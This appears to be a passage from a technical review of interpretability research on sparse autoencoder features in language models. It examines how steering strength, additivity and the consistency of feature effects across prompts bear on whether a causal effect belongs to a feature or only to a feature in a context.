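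In Daniel's experiment, pushing activations along SAE features changed the output more than pushing them in uniformly random directions, but not always more than pushing them in random directions drawn to match how real activations vary. SAE features may therefore seem important partly because they point where activations vary most.

Removing a feature can also have a very different effect from adding more of it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) mentions an earlier finding by Jack Lindsey that ablating a feature affected the model's performance much more than doubling its activation, although the two edits, −zd and +zd, are equally large.

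Normalisation can explain part of this for a feature that makes up much of the activation. Suppose the feature's contribution is perpendicular to the rest of the activation and the same length. Ablating the feature turns the activation by 45°, but doubling it turns it by only 18°. If the contribution is only a tenth as long, the angles are 5.7° and 5.6°. For such small features, the difference in effect must come from something else, such as neuron thresholds.

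### Features need different amounts of push

Features differ in how strongly the model responds to them, so no single coefficient suits them all. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (*Look Before You Steer*, 2026) selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. For each one, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, 88 of 100 features reached the target, with coefficients between 2 and 10. The other 12 did not reach it even at 20, the highest coefficient tested.

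Features whose decoder directions had many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation was −0.29 at layer 20 of the 2B model and −0.55 at layer 20 of the 9B model, but layer 24 of the 2B model showed no correlation. Khan and colleagues' explanation is that pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours. If two unit directions have a cosine of c, adding α along one adds αc along the other. When the neighbours also promote refusal, they help to reach the target.

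The correlations fit this explanation but do not test it directly. They are also too weak to say what coefficient a given feature needs.

### Suppressing three features together

Pushing along several features at once combines their effects but also makes the total push larger, so a fair comparison has to control for its size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen controlled for it with three Qwen features: philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers, and wonder. The features' directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.02 and 0.24.

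Suppressing one of the three features at −500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three at −500 often left only the format of the answer, filled with invented words and codes. One recipe was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY".

The three directions add up to a vector 1.91 times as long as each one, so the joint push at −500 had a length of about 955. It was therefore about as large as a single push at −1000, which makes these comparisons fairer:

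| Push on Qwen | Texts with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together, −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features, −500 | 0 of 360 |

The size of the push doesn't explain the placeholder codes, because random directions of the same size almost never produced them. The other sets of three features damaged the text and made it repeat itself more often than the original three did, but they didn't produce the codes.

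It is less clear that combining the features matters. In Llama, suppressing three features together broke 21% of practical answers, and suppressing one of them with a push of equal size broke 12.5%, a difference well within the uncertainty. In Gemma, adding three features at +200 each broke 58% of practical answers, while adding one of them at +200 broke none. But that feature alone broke 39% at +400, a push only slightly larger than the joint one, and the confidence intervals for the 58% and 39% results overlap slightly. The size of the push therefore probably accounts for part of the joint effect in both models.

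### Do effects add up within a prompt?

To find out whether the joint effect of several features is more than the sum of their separate effects, one needs to measure many combinations of those features on the same prompt. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, did this for the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. For each combination, they kept some of the features' contributions, removed the others, and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error. They then measured one number, such as the difference between two logits.

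Let g(S) be that number when the model keeps the set of features S. If the effects are additive, there are fixed weights θ such that

g(S) = θ₀ + sum of θᵢ over the features i in S

The SAE Additivity Residual is the share of the variance in g that the best-fitting weights leave unexplained. It is 0 if the effects add up perfectly. In the main measure, every combination of features counts equally.

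For example, suppose the output is 1 when features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. The best additive fit starts at −0.25 and adds 0.5 for each feature present.

| Features kept | Output | Additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A only | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B only | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The variance of the output is 3/16 and the mean squared error is 1/16, so interaction accounts for a third of the variance, even though neither feature has an effect alone.

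Adding up the effects of separate ablations would give a worse prediction than this fit. When both features are present, removing either A or B alone lowers the output by 1. Those effects add up to 2, but removing both features lowers the output by only 1. A small residual therefore means that some set of weights predicts the combinations well, but ablating features one at a time from the full activation may not give those weights.

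There are 65,536 ways to keep or remove 16 features. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of them, fitted the weights on 256, and tested the predictions on the other 128. They did this in 57 settings, which combined seven models, several layers and six tasks, such as copying a name or making a verb agree with its subject. The median residual was above zero in every setting. In a control with a purely linear output, it was zero to within rounding error.

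The median residuals were small, ranging from 0.015 to 0.082 across the six tasks at one fairly late layer in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. So additive weights explained more than 90% of the variance for a typical prompt. In all three models, the residual was higher for recalling facts than for copying names or subject–verb agreement.

To test whether SAE features are especially additive, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 rotated mixtures of them that covered the same directions and had the same sum. The SAE features had a lower median residual in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, it was 0.0218 for the features and 0.1196 for the mixtures. The gap was much smaller in some cases, such as the number-comparison task in the same model, where the residuals were 0.0646 and 0.0656.

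The residual may be lower partly because SAEs concentrate an effect in few features, not necessarily because later layers process each feature separately. If one feature has nearly all the effect, the output depends almost entirely on whether that feature is present, so an additive fit works however nonlinear the model is. Rotation spreads that feature over several mixtures, which can then interact.

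Ma and colleagues compared an early layer with a late one in three models and three tasks, and the residual was smaller at the late layer in eight of nine cases. For copying in Mistral, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The exception was copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.200 to 0.256. The rotated contributions also became more additive with depth in eight of nine cases, so part of the trend comes from having fewer layers left, not from better features.

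Smaller edits were also more additive. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases. The second-order formula predicts this, because halving two contributions halves their separate effects but cuts their interaction to a quarter. Since variance depends on the square of an effect, a residual that starts small should fall to about a quarter of its value.

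Much of the remaining variance came from pairs of features. Adding a weight for each pair improved the predicted ranking of combinations in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation from an already high 0.978 to 0.996.

Effects were much less additive in a steering test. Ma and colleagues took 16 features that earlier work had selected to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. They steered with 1,024 combinations of these features and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions. A fit using only the features' separate effects left a residual of 0.64, and adding the effects of pairs cut it to 0.39. Within individual subjects, adding pairs reduced the residual in nine of 14, including chemistry and history, but raised it in the other five, including law and physics. The residual could rise because it was measured on combinations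 left out of the fit.

Several differences could explain why this residual is so much higher than the earlier ones. The 16 features are in 16 different layers, so steering at one layer changes the activation that the next layer's direction is added to. Accuracy also changes only when one option overtakes another, so it can respond abruptly to smooth changes in the logits. The 0.64 therefore does not show that the effects of adding features are inherently less additive than the effects of removing them.

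### Additive within a prompt, different between prompts

The residual describes one prompt at a time, and each prompt has its own weights. Effects can therefore add up perfectly within every prompt and still differ between prompts. In this example, the output depends on features A and B as follows:

| Prompt | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

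In both prompts, the effect of keeping both features is the sum of their separate effects, so the residual is zero. But A raises the output by 2 in prompt 1 and lowers it by 1 in prompt 2. The averages over the two prompts are also additive, so they do not reveal this difference.

Conversely, the residual can be nonzero even when two features combine in the same way in every prompt. For example, if the output is 1 only when A and B are both present, the residual is one third in each prompt.

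The same interaction can appear as a residual or as a difference between prompts, depending on which features the experimenter varies. Suppose again that A matters only when B is present, but the experiment varies A and leaves B unchanged. A then adds 1 to the output in a prompt where B is active and nothing in a prompt where B is inactive. Within each prompt, the effects are additive, so the interaction shows up only as a change in A's weight between prompts. Ma and colleagues vary 16 features at one position, so interactions with any other feature, or with anything at other token positions, can change the weights without raising the residual.

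Effects add up within a prompt if the Jacobian J stays nearly constant across the activations that result from removing some of the 16 contributions. Those activations are fairly close together and share the rest of the prompt. Activations from different prompts may be further apart, and the rest of the prompt may differ too. As with any ablation, the weights also depend on how active each feature is.

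A low residual therefore mainly helps predict the effects of combinations on a prompt where someone has already measured some of them. Using the same weights on a new prompt requires separate evidence that they also work there.

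## How consistent are a feature's effects across prompts?

Additivity within one prompt does not show that a feature has the same effect in another. Two studies compared a feature's logit effects across many prompts. Hoang and colleagues removed features in contexts where they were active, while Duan added features, often in contexts where they were inactive. Both found little agreement between contexts in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B. Duan found much more agreement in two smaller models.

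### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues expected the consistency of a feature's effects to depend on its function. They distinguished value-like features from pointer-like ones, borrowing the terms from programming. A value-like feature carries a fixed piece of information, such as the country France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying an earlier word. If a feature helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, its logit effects should differ even though its function is the same.

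They looked for both kinds in three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU SAE is trained with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active features. The Matryoshka SAE is related to TopK and also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

Four tasks supplied the pointer-like features:

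- Copying: a random series of words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- Word Content: the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to pairs of words, and the model has to give the label of a pair hidden among other words.
- PrOntoQA: the model has to apply rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- Translation: the model translates a word after seeing a few examples. Hoang and colleagues treat this task as mixed, because the answer also depends on vocabulary the model already knows.

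Each task had 50,000 examples that the model answered correctly. A feature counted as pointer-like if it was active at the last token in at least 90% of them and met a similar rule for activity across prompt templates. This gave 239 selections over the four tasks and three SAEs. Some features were selected more than once because they met the rules in several tasks.

The value-like features came from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities. A search procedure looked for features that, when copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other attributes such as its language. It selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. The ReLU features make up a fifth of that SAE's dictionary, so many of them may have little to do with countries. None of the value-like features was also pointer-like.

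The pointer-like features clearly matter to the model. Hoang and colleagues removed all the features selected for a task at once and measured accuracy on examples that the model had previously answered correctly. They compared this with removing equally many other features that were active about as often and as strongly. These are the results for the TopK SAE:

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without the comparison features |
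|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Word Content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| PrOntoQA | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Accuracy fell further than in the comparison for every task and SAE, though only slightly further for copying in the ReLU SAE (95.7%, against 98.3% in the comparison). Because the test removed the features together, it does not show that each one is necessary.

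### The shape of a feature's effects

For each feature, Hoang and colleagues took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, removed it, and recorded the logit effect in each. They scaled every effect to length 1, so that only its direction counted, and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of contexts. They then tested for several shapes in a fixed order and gave the feature the first label that fitted. The main requirements were:

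| Shape | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| One direction | The cosine between two contexts averages at least 0.80 |
| One axis, both signs | Most of the variation lies along one line, with at least 15% of contexts on each side |
| Several directions | The contexts form two to four stable groups, each with an average cosine of at least 0.70 |
| Low-dimensional space | A few dimensions, at most eight, hold at least 90% of the variation, or two to four hold at least 80% of what remains around the average direction |
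| Diffuse | No simpler shape fits, and the effects spread over many dimensions |
| Undefined | Neither a simpler shape nor the diffuse label fits |

A feature has one direction if it always lowers the same logits in the same proportions. A feature has one axis with both signs if removing it favours "France" over "Japan" in some prompts and the reverse in others. Averaging these effects would make the feature look as if it did almost nothing. A feature with several directions has a few distinct effects, perhaps one for each type of prompt. If the effects lie in a low-dimensional space, they can be mixtures of a few basic ones, so they vary in only a limited number of ways.

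Value-like features needed at least eight usable contexts, which left 7,715, 1,167 and 1,750 of them in the three SAEs.

| Shape | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| One axis, both signs | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Several directions | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Low-dimensional space | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
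| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Only 3 of 239 pointer-like features and 25 of 10,632 value-like features had effects that shared one direction, so value-like features were no more likely to have a single direction even though they carry a fixed piece of information. But their effects more often lay in a low-dimensional space. This was true of 14% of value-like features in the ReLU SAE, 36% in TopK and 30% in Matryoshka, compared with about 1% of pointer-like features.

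Hoang and colleagues suggest why even a feature for France might have different effects in different prompts. Removing the feature reduces support for French answers, but what gains support instead depends partly on the prompt. It may be another country in one sentence and a different language in another. In a third, the change may be mostly grammatical.

### How much the labels can support

More than half of the features are labeled undefined. These features failed the one-direction test, which adds to the evidence that one-direction features are rare. But they did not qualify as diffuse either, and some may have moderately consistent effects, with an average cosine of, say, 0.5 or 0.6. Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their claims about shapes to these features.

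The number of contexts also complicates the comparison between value-like and pointer-like features. Eight vectors never need more than eight dimensions, so under the published rules eight unrelated effects would pass as an eight-dimensional space, whereas 64 would not. Pointer-like features are active in nearly all of 50,000 examples, so they should easily supply 64 contexts, but a value-like feature may have only eight. Hoang and colleagues mark results from fewer than 32 contexts as exploratory, but the counts in the table include them. This difference in context counts could explain part of the gap between 1% and 14–36%. The one-direction test avoids this problem because the cosines of unrelated effects average about zero however few contexts there are.

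The 90% rule also affects the result. The answers differ from example to example, so the rule excludes a feature that is active only when the answer is "apple" and admits features that are active whatever the answer is. If a feature of the second kind helps to produce the answer, its effects have to vary. The diffuse effects of pointer-like features are therefore partly a consequence of how Hoang and colleagues chose them. The rule does not guarantee diffuse effects, because a feature that always promoted a line break would have met it and had one direction.

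Some features that are active nearly all the time may also not be specific to copying or rules. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features that track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, information the model can use in almost any prompt. Constant activity does not explain the loss of accuracy in the joint ablation, because the comparison features were about equally active. However, the selected sets could still contain a few such general-purpose features.

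All of this concerns one layer of one model, on structured prompts.

### Effect stability in four models

Duan steered 300 features in each of four models on Wikipedia text, adding each feature's decoder direction at the last token of a 48-token passage with α = 1. Effect stability is the average cosine between each context's logit effect and the mean effect. Duan calls this signed stability and also computes an absolute version that ignores the sign of each cosine. If a feature has one effect in most contexts and the exact opposite in the rest, the absolute score is 1 and the signed score is lower.

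The clearest results come from a test on new passages, which used two groups of 25–32 features in each model. Duan had predicted from other properties that one group would steer cleanly and the other would not. The table gives the absolute scores, and the last column gives an estimate of the average cosine between a feature's effects in two different contexts.

| Model | Layers after the push | Predicted clean | Predicted messy | Average cosine between two contexts |
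|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.64–0.77 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.29–0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | Below 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.22 | 0.21 | At most about 0.04 |

The estimates in the last column follow from a simple relation. If all n effects have the same length and the average cosine between two of them is c, the signed score R satisfies

R² = c + (1 − c)/n

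In GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, the signed and absolute scores were the same to three decimal places. In Gemma-2-2B, the signed scores were much lower than the absolute scores, at 0.10 for the clean group and 0.08 for the messy one, and the estimate uses the signed scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate uses the absolute scores, which may be too high but cannot be too low.

By the same relation, Hoang and colleagues' requirement of an average cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an effect stability of about 0.90 with 64 contexts. Even the clean group in Pythia-70M falls slightly short of that on average. Hoang and colleagues therefore found almost no features with one direction partly because their cut-off was strict, and that result alone would be compatible with fairly consistent effects. But Duan also steered after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where Hoang and colleagues did, and found almost no agreement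 there without using any cut-off.

### What would unrelated effects score?

Effects that don't agree at all can still have an effect stability of 0.2, because each effect is part of the average it is compared with. For example, if four effects each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, their average has length 0.5, and each effect has a cosine of 0.5 with it. The score is then 0.5, although the effects have nothing in common. For n such effects, the formula above with c = 0 gives R = 1/√n.

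| Contexts | Score of unrelated effects |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 |
| 48 | 0.14 |
| 256 | 0.06 |
| 512 | 0.04 |

The chance level depends on n, the number of contexts. Duan first measured each of the 300 features on 48 contexts: 16 where it was most active, 16 chosen at random, and 16 where it was weak or inactive. This gives a chance level of 0.14. For the test on new passages, Duan lists 512 contexts for GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M and 256 for the other two models, but it is less clear whether every feature was tested on all of them. The Gemma scores suggest that every feature was tested on all or nearly all of them, because the measured signed scores were 0.07–0.10, while unrelated effects would have scored about 0.14 with only 48 contexts.

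If n was 256, the chance level is 0.06, and the signed scores in Gemma-2-2B are barely above it. The scores in Llama-3.1-8B are above it, but an average cosine of 0.04 is still very weak agreement. A feature's effect in one context would be almost no help in predicting the direction of its effect in another.

The absolute scores in Gemma-2-2B look better only because ignoring the sign raises the chance level, and adding contexts does not fully remove this advantage. Two random directions in a space of k dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.8/√k. If unrelated effects are spread evenly over 16 dimensions, their absolute score is about 0.2 even with many contexts. The scores of 0.17–0.21 in Gemma-2-2B are therefore not good evidence even for a shared axis. Llama-3.1-8B seems different. When Duan repeated the experiment on it with a larger SAE, the signed scores of 0.20–0.25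 were almost as high as the absolute ones.

### Is it the model or the depth?

The four models differ in size, training data and type of SAE, but the pattern in the table also fits the number of layers after the push. Effects are most consistent in Pythia-70M, which has one layer left, and next most consistent in GPT-2 small, which has four. The other two models have 13 and 15. The first-order expansion from earlier has 2 terms for Pythia-70M, 16 for GPT-2 small and more than 8,000 for each of the others. In each case, all but one of the terms depend on the context.

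This is only a correlation across four models, and Duan did not vary the layer within a model. Still, it is a reason not to conclude that features in larger models are inherently less consistent. Pushing a feature near the end of Llama-3.1-8B might have effects about as stable as those in Pythia-70M. Hoang and colleagues propose a related experiment that would measure a feature's effects at each successive layer to find where they start to diverge.

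### Weak pushes and silent features

Duan's pushes were small. In GPT-2 small, doubling or halving α barely changed the clean group's stability, which was 0.6029 at α = 0.5 and 0.6036 at α = 2. This matches the linear approximation, so the scores reflect how the Jacobian varies between contexts. They do not cover the strong pushes that people often use to change a model's behaviour.

In Gemma-2-2B the pushes may have been too small to measure well. The average effect had a length of about 34, which is a typical change of 0.07 in each of the 256,000 logits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.06 apart, so if Duan ran the model in that format, rounding could account for part of the change. Rounding errors are unrelated between contexts and would lower the score. The average effect was almost equally long in every group of Gemma features, between 33.3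 and 34.2, which may also be a sign of rounding. This explanation remains a guess because Duan tested other strengths only in GPT-2 small. Hoang and colleagues removed each feature's whole contribution, which is usually a larger edit, and their results for the same layer do not depend on whether Duan's pushes were too small.

The choice of passages also matters, because the features Duan sampled were active in only 1–2% of passages on average. A random passage is therefore nearly always one where the feature is inactive, and adding the feature there may activate connections that the model never relies on, such as the accidental ones described earlier. This is the right test for steering, which adds the feature whether or not the prompt would have activated it. Removing the feature where it is active is more informative for an auditor who wants to know what it does when the model itself uses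 it. Both tests gave low agreement in Gemma-2-2B, so the use of inactive contexts is unlikely to fully explain the inconsistency.

The size of the effect, which effect stability mostly doesn't measure, also varied across contexts under a fixed push. Its standard deviation was about 26% of the mean in Pythia-70M, 30% in GPT-2 small and 45% in Gemma-2-2B.

### One token or the whole vocabulary?

Both studies give every logit equal weight, though most logits belong to tokens that are very unlikely to come next. So a feature could reliably have one useful effect and still get a low score.

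Suppose a feature raises the logit of "Paris" by exactly 1 in every context, and also moves each of 256,000 other logits up or down by 0.01, at random in each context. Together, the random changes have a length of about 5.06, so the consistent change is only a small part of the whole vector. Over many contexts, the effect stability is 1/√(1 + 5.06²), or about 0.19, which is close to the scores in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with this feature would still reliably promote "Paris".

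Cosine similarity can also make a feature's effects look more consistent than they are. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it can raise the cosine between two effects, and neither study removes such shared shifts. For example, with three tokens, the effects (5, 4, 4) and (4, 5, 4) favour different tokens but have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting the average change from each effect lowers the cosine to −0.5. It is not known whether shared shifts contribute to the high scores in Pythia-70M.

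There is some evidence that features can affect a single token consistently. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* tests features whose decoder directions are close to the embedding of one token. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, layer and SAE type, removing these features lowered that token's logit more than removing similarly active features did. In Llama-3.1-8B, removal lowered the token's average logit for 88% of 2,872 such features.

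Those figures are averages over all the positions where a feature was active, so they do not show how often the logit rose instead. Many of the effects were also small. Across six models, removing a feature for a number or digit lowered that token's logit by 0.52 on average, but the average for content nouns was only 0.06, and 13% of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. The selection rule required each feature's direction to match its token, so these are the features most likely to have a consistent effect on one token.

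A score that weighted each token by its probability, or included only the ten most likely tokens, would better match what people notice when they steer. But it would still count copying "apple" and copying "car" as different effects, because it distinguishes effects by token rather than by role.

### Can stability be predicted in advance?

Duan tried to predict which features steer consistently without testing each one in hundreds of contexts. The predictions used properties that are easy to compute: the lengths of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, how close its decoder direction is to others in the dictionary, which other features are active at the same time, and how its direct effect is distributed over the vocabulary. A linear model predicted the signed stability of features it had not been trained on. To check that these predictions did not just reflect which features had large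 effects, Duan also had the model predict the part of stability that effect size and natural activation could not explain.

| Model | Rank correlation with signed stability | After removing effect size and activation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The best predictor of a feature's stability differed between models. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, it was crowding, which is how similar a feature's decoder direction is to its nearest neighbours. In Pythia-70M, more crowded features were less stable (correlation −0.36). The best predictor was the length of the encoder vector in Gemma-2-2B and the length of the decoder vector in Llama-3.1-8B. A rule for predicting stability in one model may therefore not work in another.

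Khan and colleagues found that crowded features tend to need a smaller push to make a model refuse, and attributed this to help from neighbouring features. If those neighbours respond differently in different contexts, the overlap that reduces the push needed could also make the effect less consistent. However, they studied refusal rates in larger models, not logit effects in Pythia-70M, so the two results may be unrelated.

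The harder test was to choose features by their predicted score and check how they did on new passages. The clean and messy groups come from this test. The score combined high stability with low collateral, which is the number of features in a later SAE that change noticeably, relative to the size of the logit effect.

Choosing clean features worked best in GPT-2 small, where they were more stable than the messy ones (0.61 compared with 0.54) and had less collateral. In Pythia-70M the clean features were also more stable, but they had larger effects. In Llama-3.1-8B stability did not differ significantly, though collateral was about a quarter lower for the clean group. In Gemma-2-2B the clean group had a lower absolute score than the messy one (0.17 compared with 0.21), but the difference was well within chance. Its signed score was slightly higher (0.096 compared with 0.077), but not by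 enough to be of practical use.

When Duan switched to a larger SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, selecting features by the full set of properties again did not yield significantly more stable ones. Selecting by properties of the direct effect alone did, with absolute scores of 0.26 and 0.21, but that was one of several selection methods, and the difference was modest. So screening raised stability where it was already fairly high, and did little in the two larger models, where users would need it most. Screening for stability alone might do better, since a score that also rewards low collateral can favour a feature with inconsistent effects.

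Guo and colleagues explain why statistics from natural prompts can never be enough on their own to predict the effects of steering. If activations never vary along some direction on natural prompts, two models could behave identically on all of those prompts and yet respond differently to steering along that direction. Correlations, differences between averages and trained classifiers would be the same for both models. Several of Duan's predictors avoid part of this limit by using the weights of the SAE or the model, but none uses the weights of the layers in between, which determine how the Jacobian varies.

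The alternative is to run a few test interventions, as Arad and colleagues did with their output score. Later, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose features by how much steering changed the model's confidence in its next token, which gave better steering than the output score in all three models tested. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge each feature from descriptions of both what activates it and what it does to the output. On 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over different numbers of features kept, this selection scored 23% higher than using all the features and 31% higher than selecting by output score, which therefore did slightly worse than no selection.

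These methods aim for good steering on average, but a feature that steers well on average can still fail on a substantial minority of prompts. A developer who needs consistency could use the same number of test interventions to steer each candidate on several unrelated prompts and compare the effects on the tokens that matter. With only four prompts, however, even unrelated effects have a stability of 0.5, so the average cosine between the effects on each pair of prompts is a safer score.

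## Can a causal effect belong to a feature, or only to a feature in a context?

In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, most features have different logit effects in different prompts. Whether such a feature still has an effect of its own depends on what we mean by that. The claim that a feature promotes "France", for example, could mean at least four things:

| View | What "this feature promotes 'France'" means |
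|---|---|
| Unanimity | Adding the feature favours "France" in every context |
| Average effect | Adding it favours "France" on average over a stated set of prompts |
| Single case | Adding it at this layer, position and strength favoured "France" after this prompt, and the claim covers nothing else |
| Rule | The feature's effect follows from the context by a fixed rule, which gives "France" in contexts of a certain kind |

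The same results can make the claim true on one view and false on another.

### The same effect in every context

People who speak of "the France direction" usually assume something like unanimity. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized this idea in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as something that can change in the output while everything else stays the same. For example, changing male to female turns "king" into "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if each can change regardless of the other's value. Male–female and English–French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

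One way to define a male–female direction is to compare contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second makes the next word more likely to be female without changing the probability of any separable concept. If the differences between the model's final vectors for all such pairs point the same way, the shared direction v represents the concept.

The formula for the logits explains why adding v would work in every context. Let λ be the final vector and γ(y) the output vector of word y, so that the logit of y is λ · γ(y). Adding cv to λ changes the logit of "queen" minus the logit of "king" by

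c v · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

This expression does not contain λ, so the change is the same after every prompt. Park and colleagues prove that, for positive c, the change is positive for pairs of words that differ in the target concept and zero for pairs that differ only in a separable concept, such as "king" and "roi". Adding v therefore raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the relative probability of "king" and "roi".

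However, λ is the vector that the output layer takes as input, so the theorem covers only the direct effect. A feature in a middle layer also acts through later layers, as in the two-neuron example. The theorem applies to such a feature only if the total change in λ is a positive multiple of v in every context, which researchers would have to test for each feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar point about studies that assume the hypothesis to justify their methods. These studies' measurements remain valid for the models they tested, but the justification is weaker if nobody has checked the assumption.

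The requirement to leave other concepts unchanged is also hard to meet. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. Their directions cannot all be at right angles, so changing one concept affects the others. In general, a space with D dimensions allows at most D concepts to each change without affecting the rest. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, while the SAEs that Hoang and colleagues studied have about 65,000 features each.

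Philosophers have had a similar argument about causes in populations. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Nancy Cartwright (1979) proposed that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every group of cases that are alike in the effect's other causes. One of her examples resembles an interaction between two features. Swallowing an acid poison can kill, and so can swallowing an alkali, but someone who swallows both may survive. Cartwright therefore narrows the claims to say that acid causes death in people who have not taken alkali, and alkali causes death in people who have not taken acid. In *Probabilistic Causality*, Ellery Eells (1991) also requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every context. He describes a factor that raises the probability in some contexts and lowers it in others as having a mixed role in the population as a whole.

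John Dupré (1984), in *Probabilistic Causality Emancipated*, objected that this standard is too strict. If researchers found a rare physiological condition in which smoking protects against lung cancer, we would still say that smoking causes lung cancer. Likewise, if a feature makes "France" more likely after 9,999 of 10,000 prompts, one exception seems a poor reason to deny that it promotes "France".

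How much an exception matters depends partly on who chooses the prompts. A health warning can be useful despite rare exceptions, because nobody acquires a rare condition to get around it. But people do search for prompts that get past a safeguard. An auditor who wants to claim that a feature always suppresses dangerous advice therefore needs the effect to hold in every context, even if few features meet that standard.

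### An average over a set of prompts

Dupré's alternative was to judge a cause by its average effect in a fair sample of the population. For a feature, this is

average effect = sum over contexts x of p(x) × (effect in x)

where p(x) is the share of context x in the set. The average is well defined even when the effects differ, and it is useful to a developer whose users write prompts like those in the set. It is also what most experiments measure. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put it, interventions such as ablation support claims about how an edit changes some measure of behaviour over a set of prompts.

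In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) measured the average effects of steering Gemma-2-2B with each of the 16,384 features of a layer 12 SAE. For every feature, they generated 896 steered texts of 32 tokens, passed the texts back through the model, and recorded how active each SAE feature was. They defined the effect of steering as each SAE feature's average activation over all texts and positions, minus its average for unsteered text.

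They then trained a linear function to predict these effects from the steering vector:

predicted average effect = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, and M and b are numbers learned from 50,000 examples. The function does not take the prompt as an input, so its prediction for a given vector is the same for every prompt. Chalnev and colleagues used it to build vectors that should activate one chosen feature with few side effects.

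Another language model rated the steered texts for topic and coherence, and the product of the two ratings gave a score between 0 and 1. For London, the best score was 0.58 with the new vector and 0.01 with the decoder direction of an SAE feature. For weddings, the scores were 0.55 and 0.24. The new method beat both the decoder direction and a vector of average differences on seven of nine topics, so average effects were regular enough to be useful. But every text began with "I think", so the test did not measure whether the London vector would work equally well after a recipe or a line of code.

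An average also hides how an effect is distributed. Each of these features raises a logit by 1 on average over 100 prompts:

| Effects on the logit | Average | Prompts where the logit rises |
|---|---|---|
| +1 in all 100 prompts | +1 | 100% |
| +2 in 75 prompts, −2 in 25 | +1 | 75% |
| +10 in 10 prompts, none in 90 | +1 | 10% |

Opposite effects can partly cancel. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* reports that one group of single-feature interventions on multiple-choice questions turned 6 wrong answers right and 14 right answers wrong. This is a net loss of 8 right answers, although 20 answers changed. The counts combine several interventions, so they do not show that any one feature had both effects.

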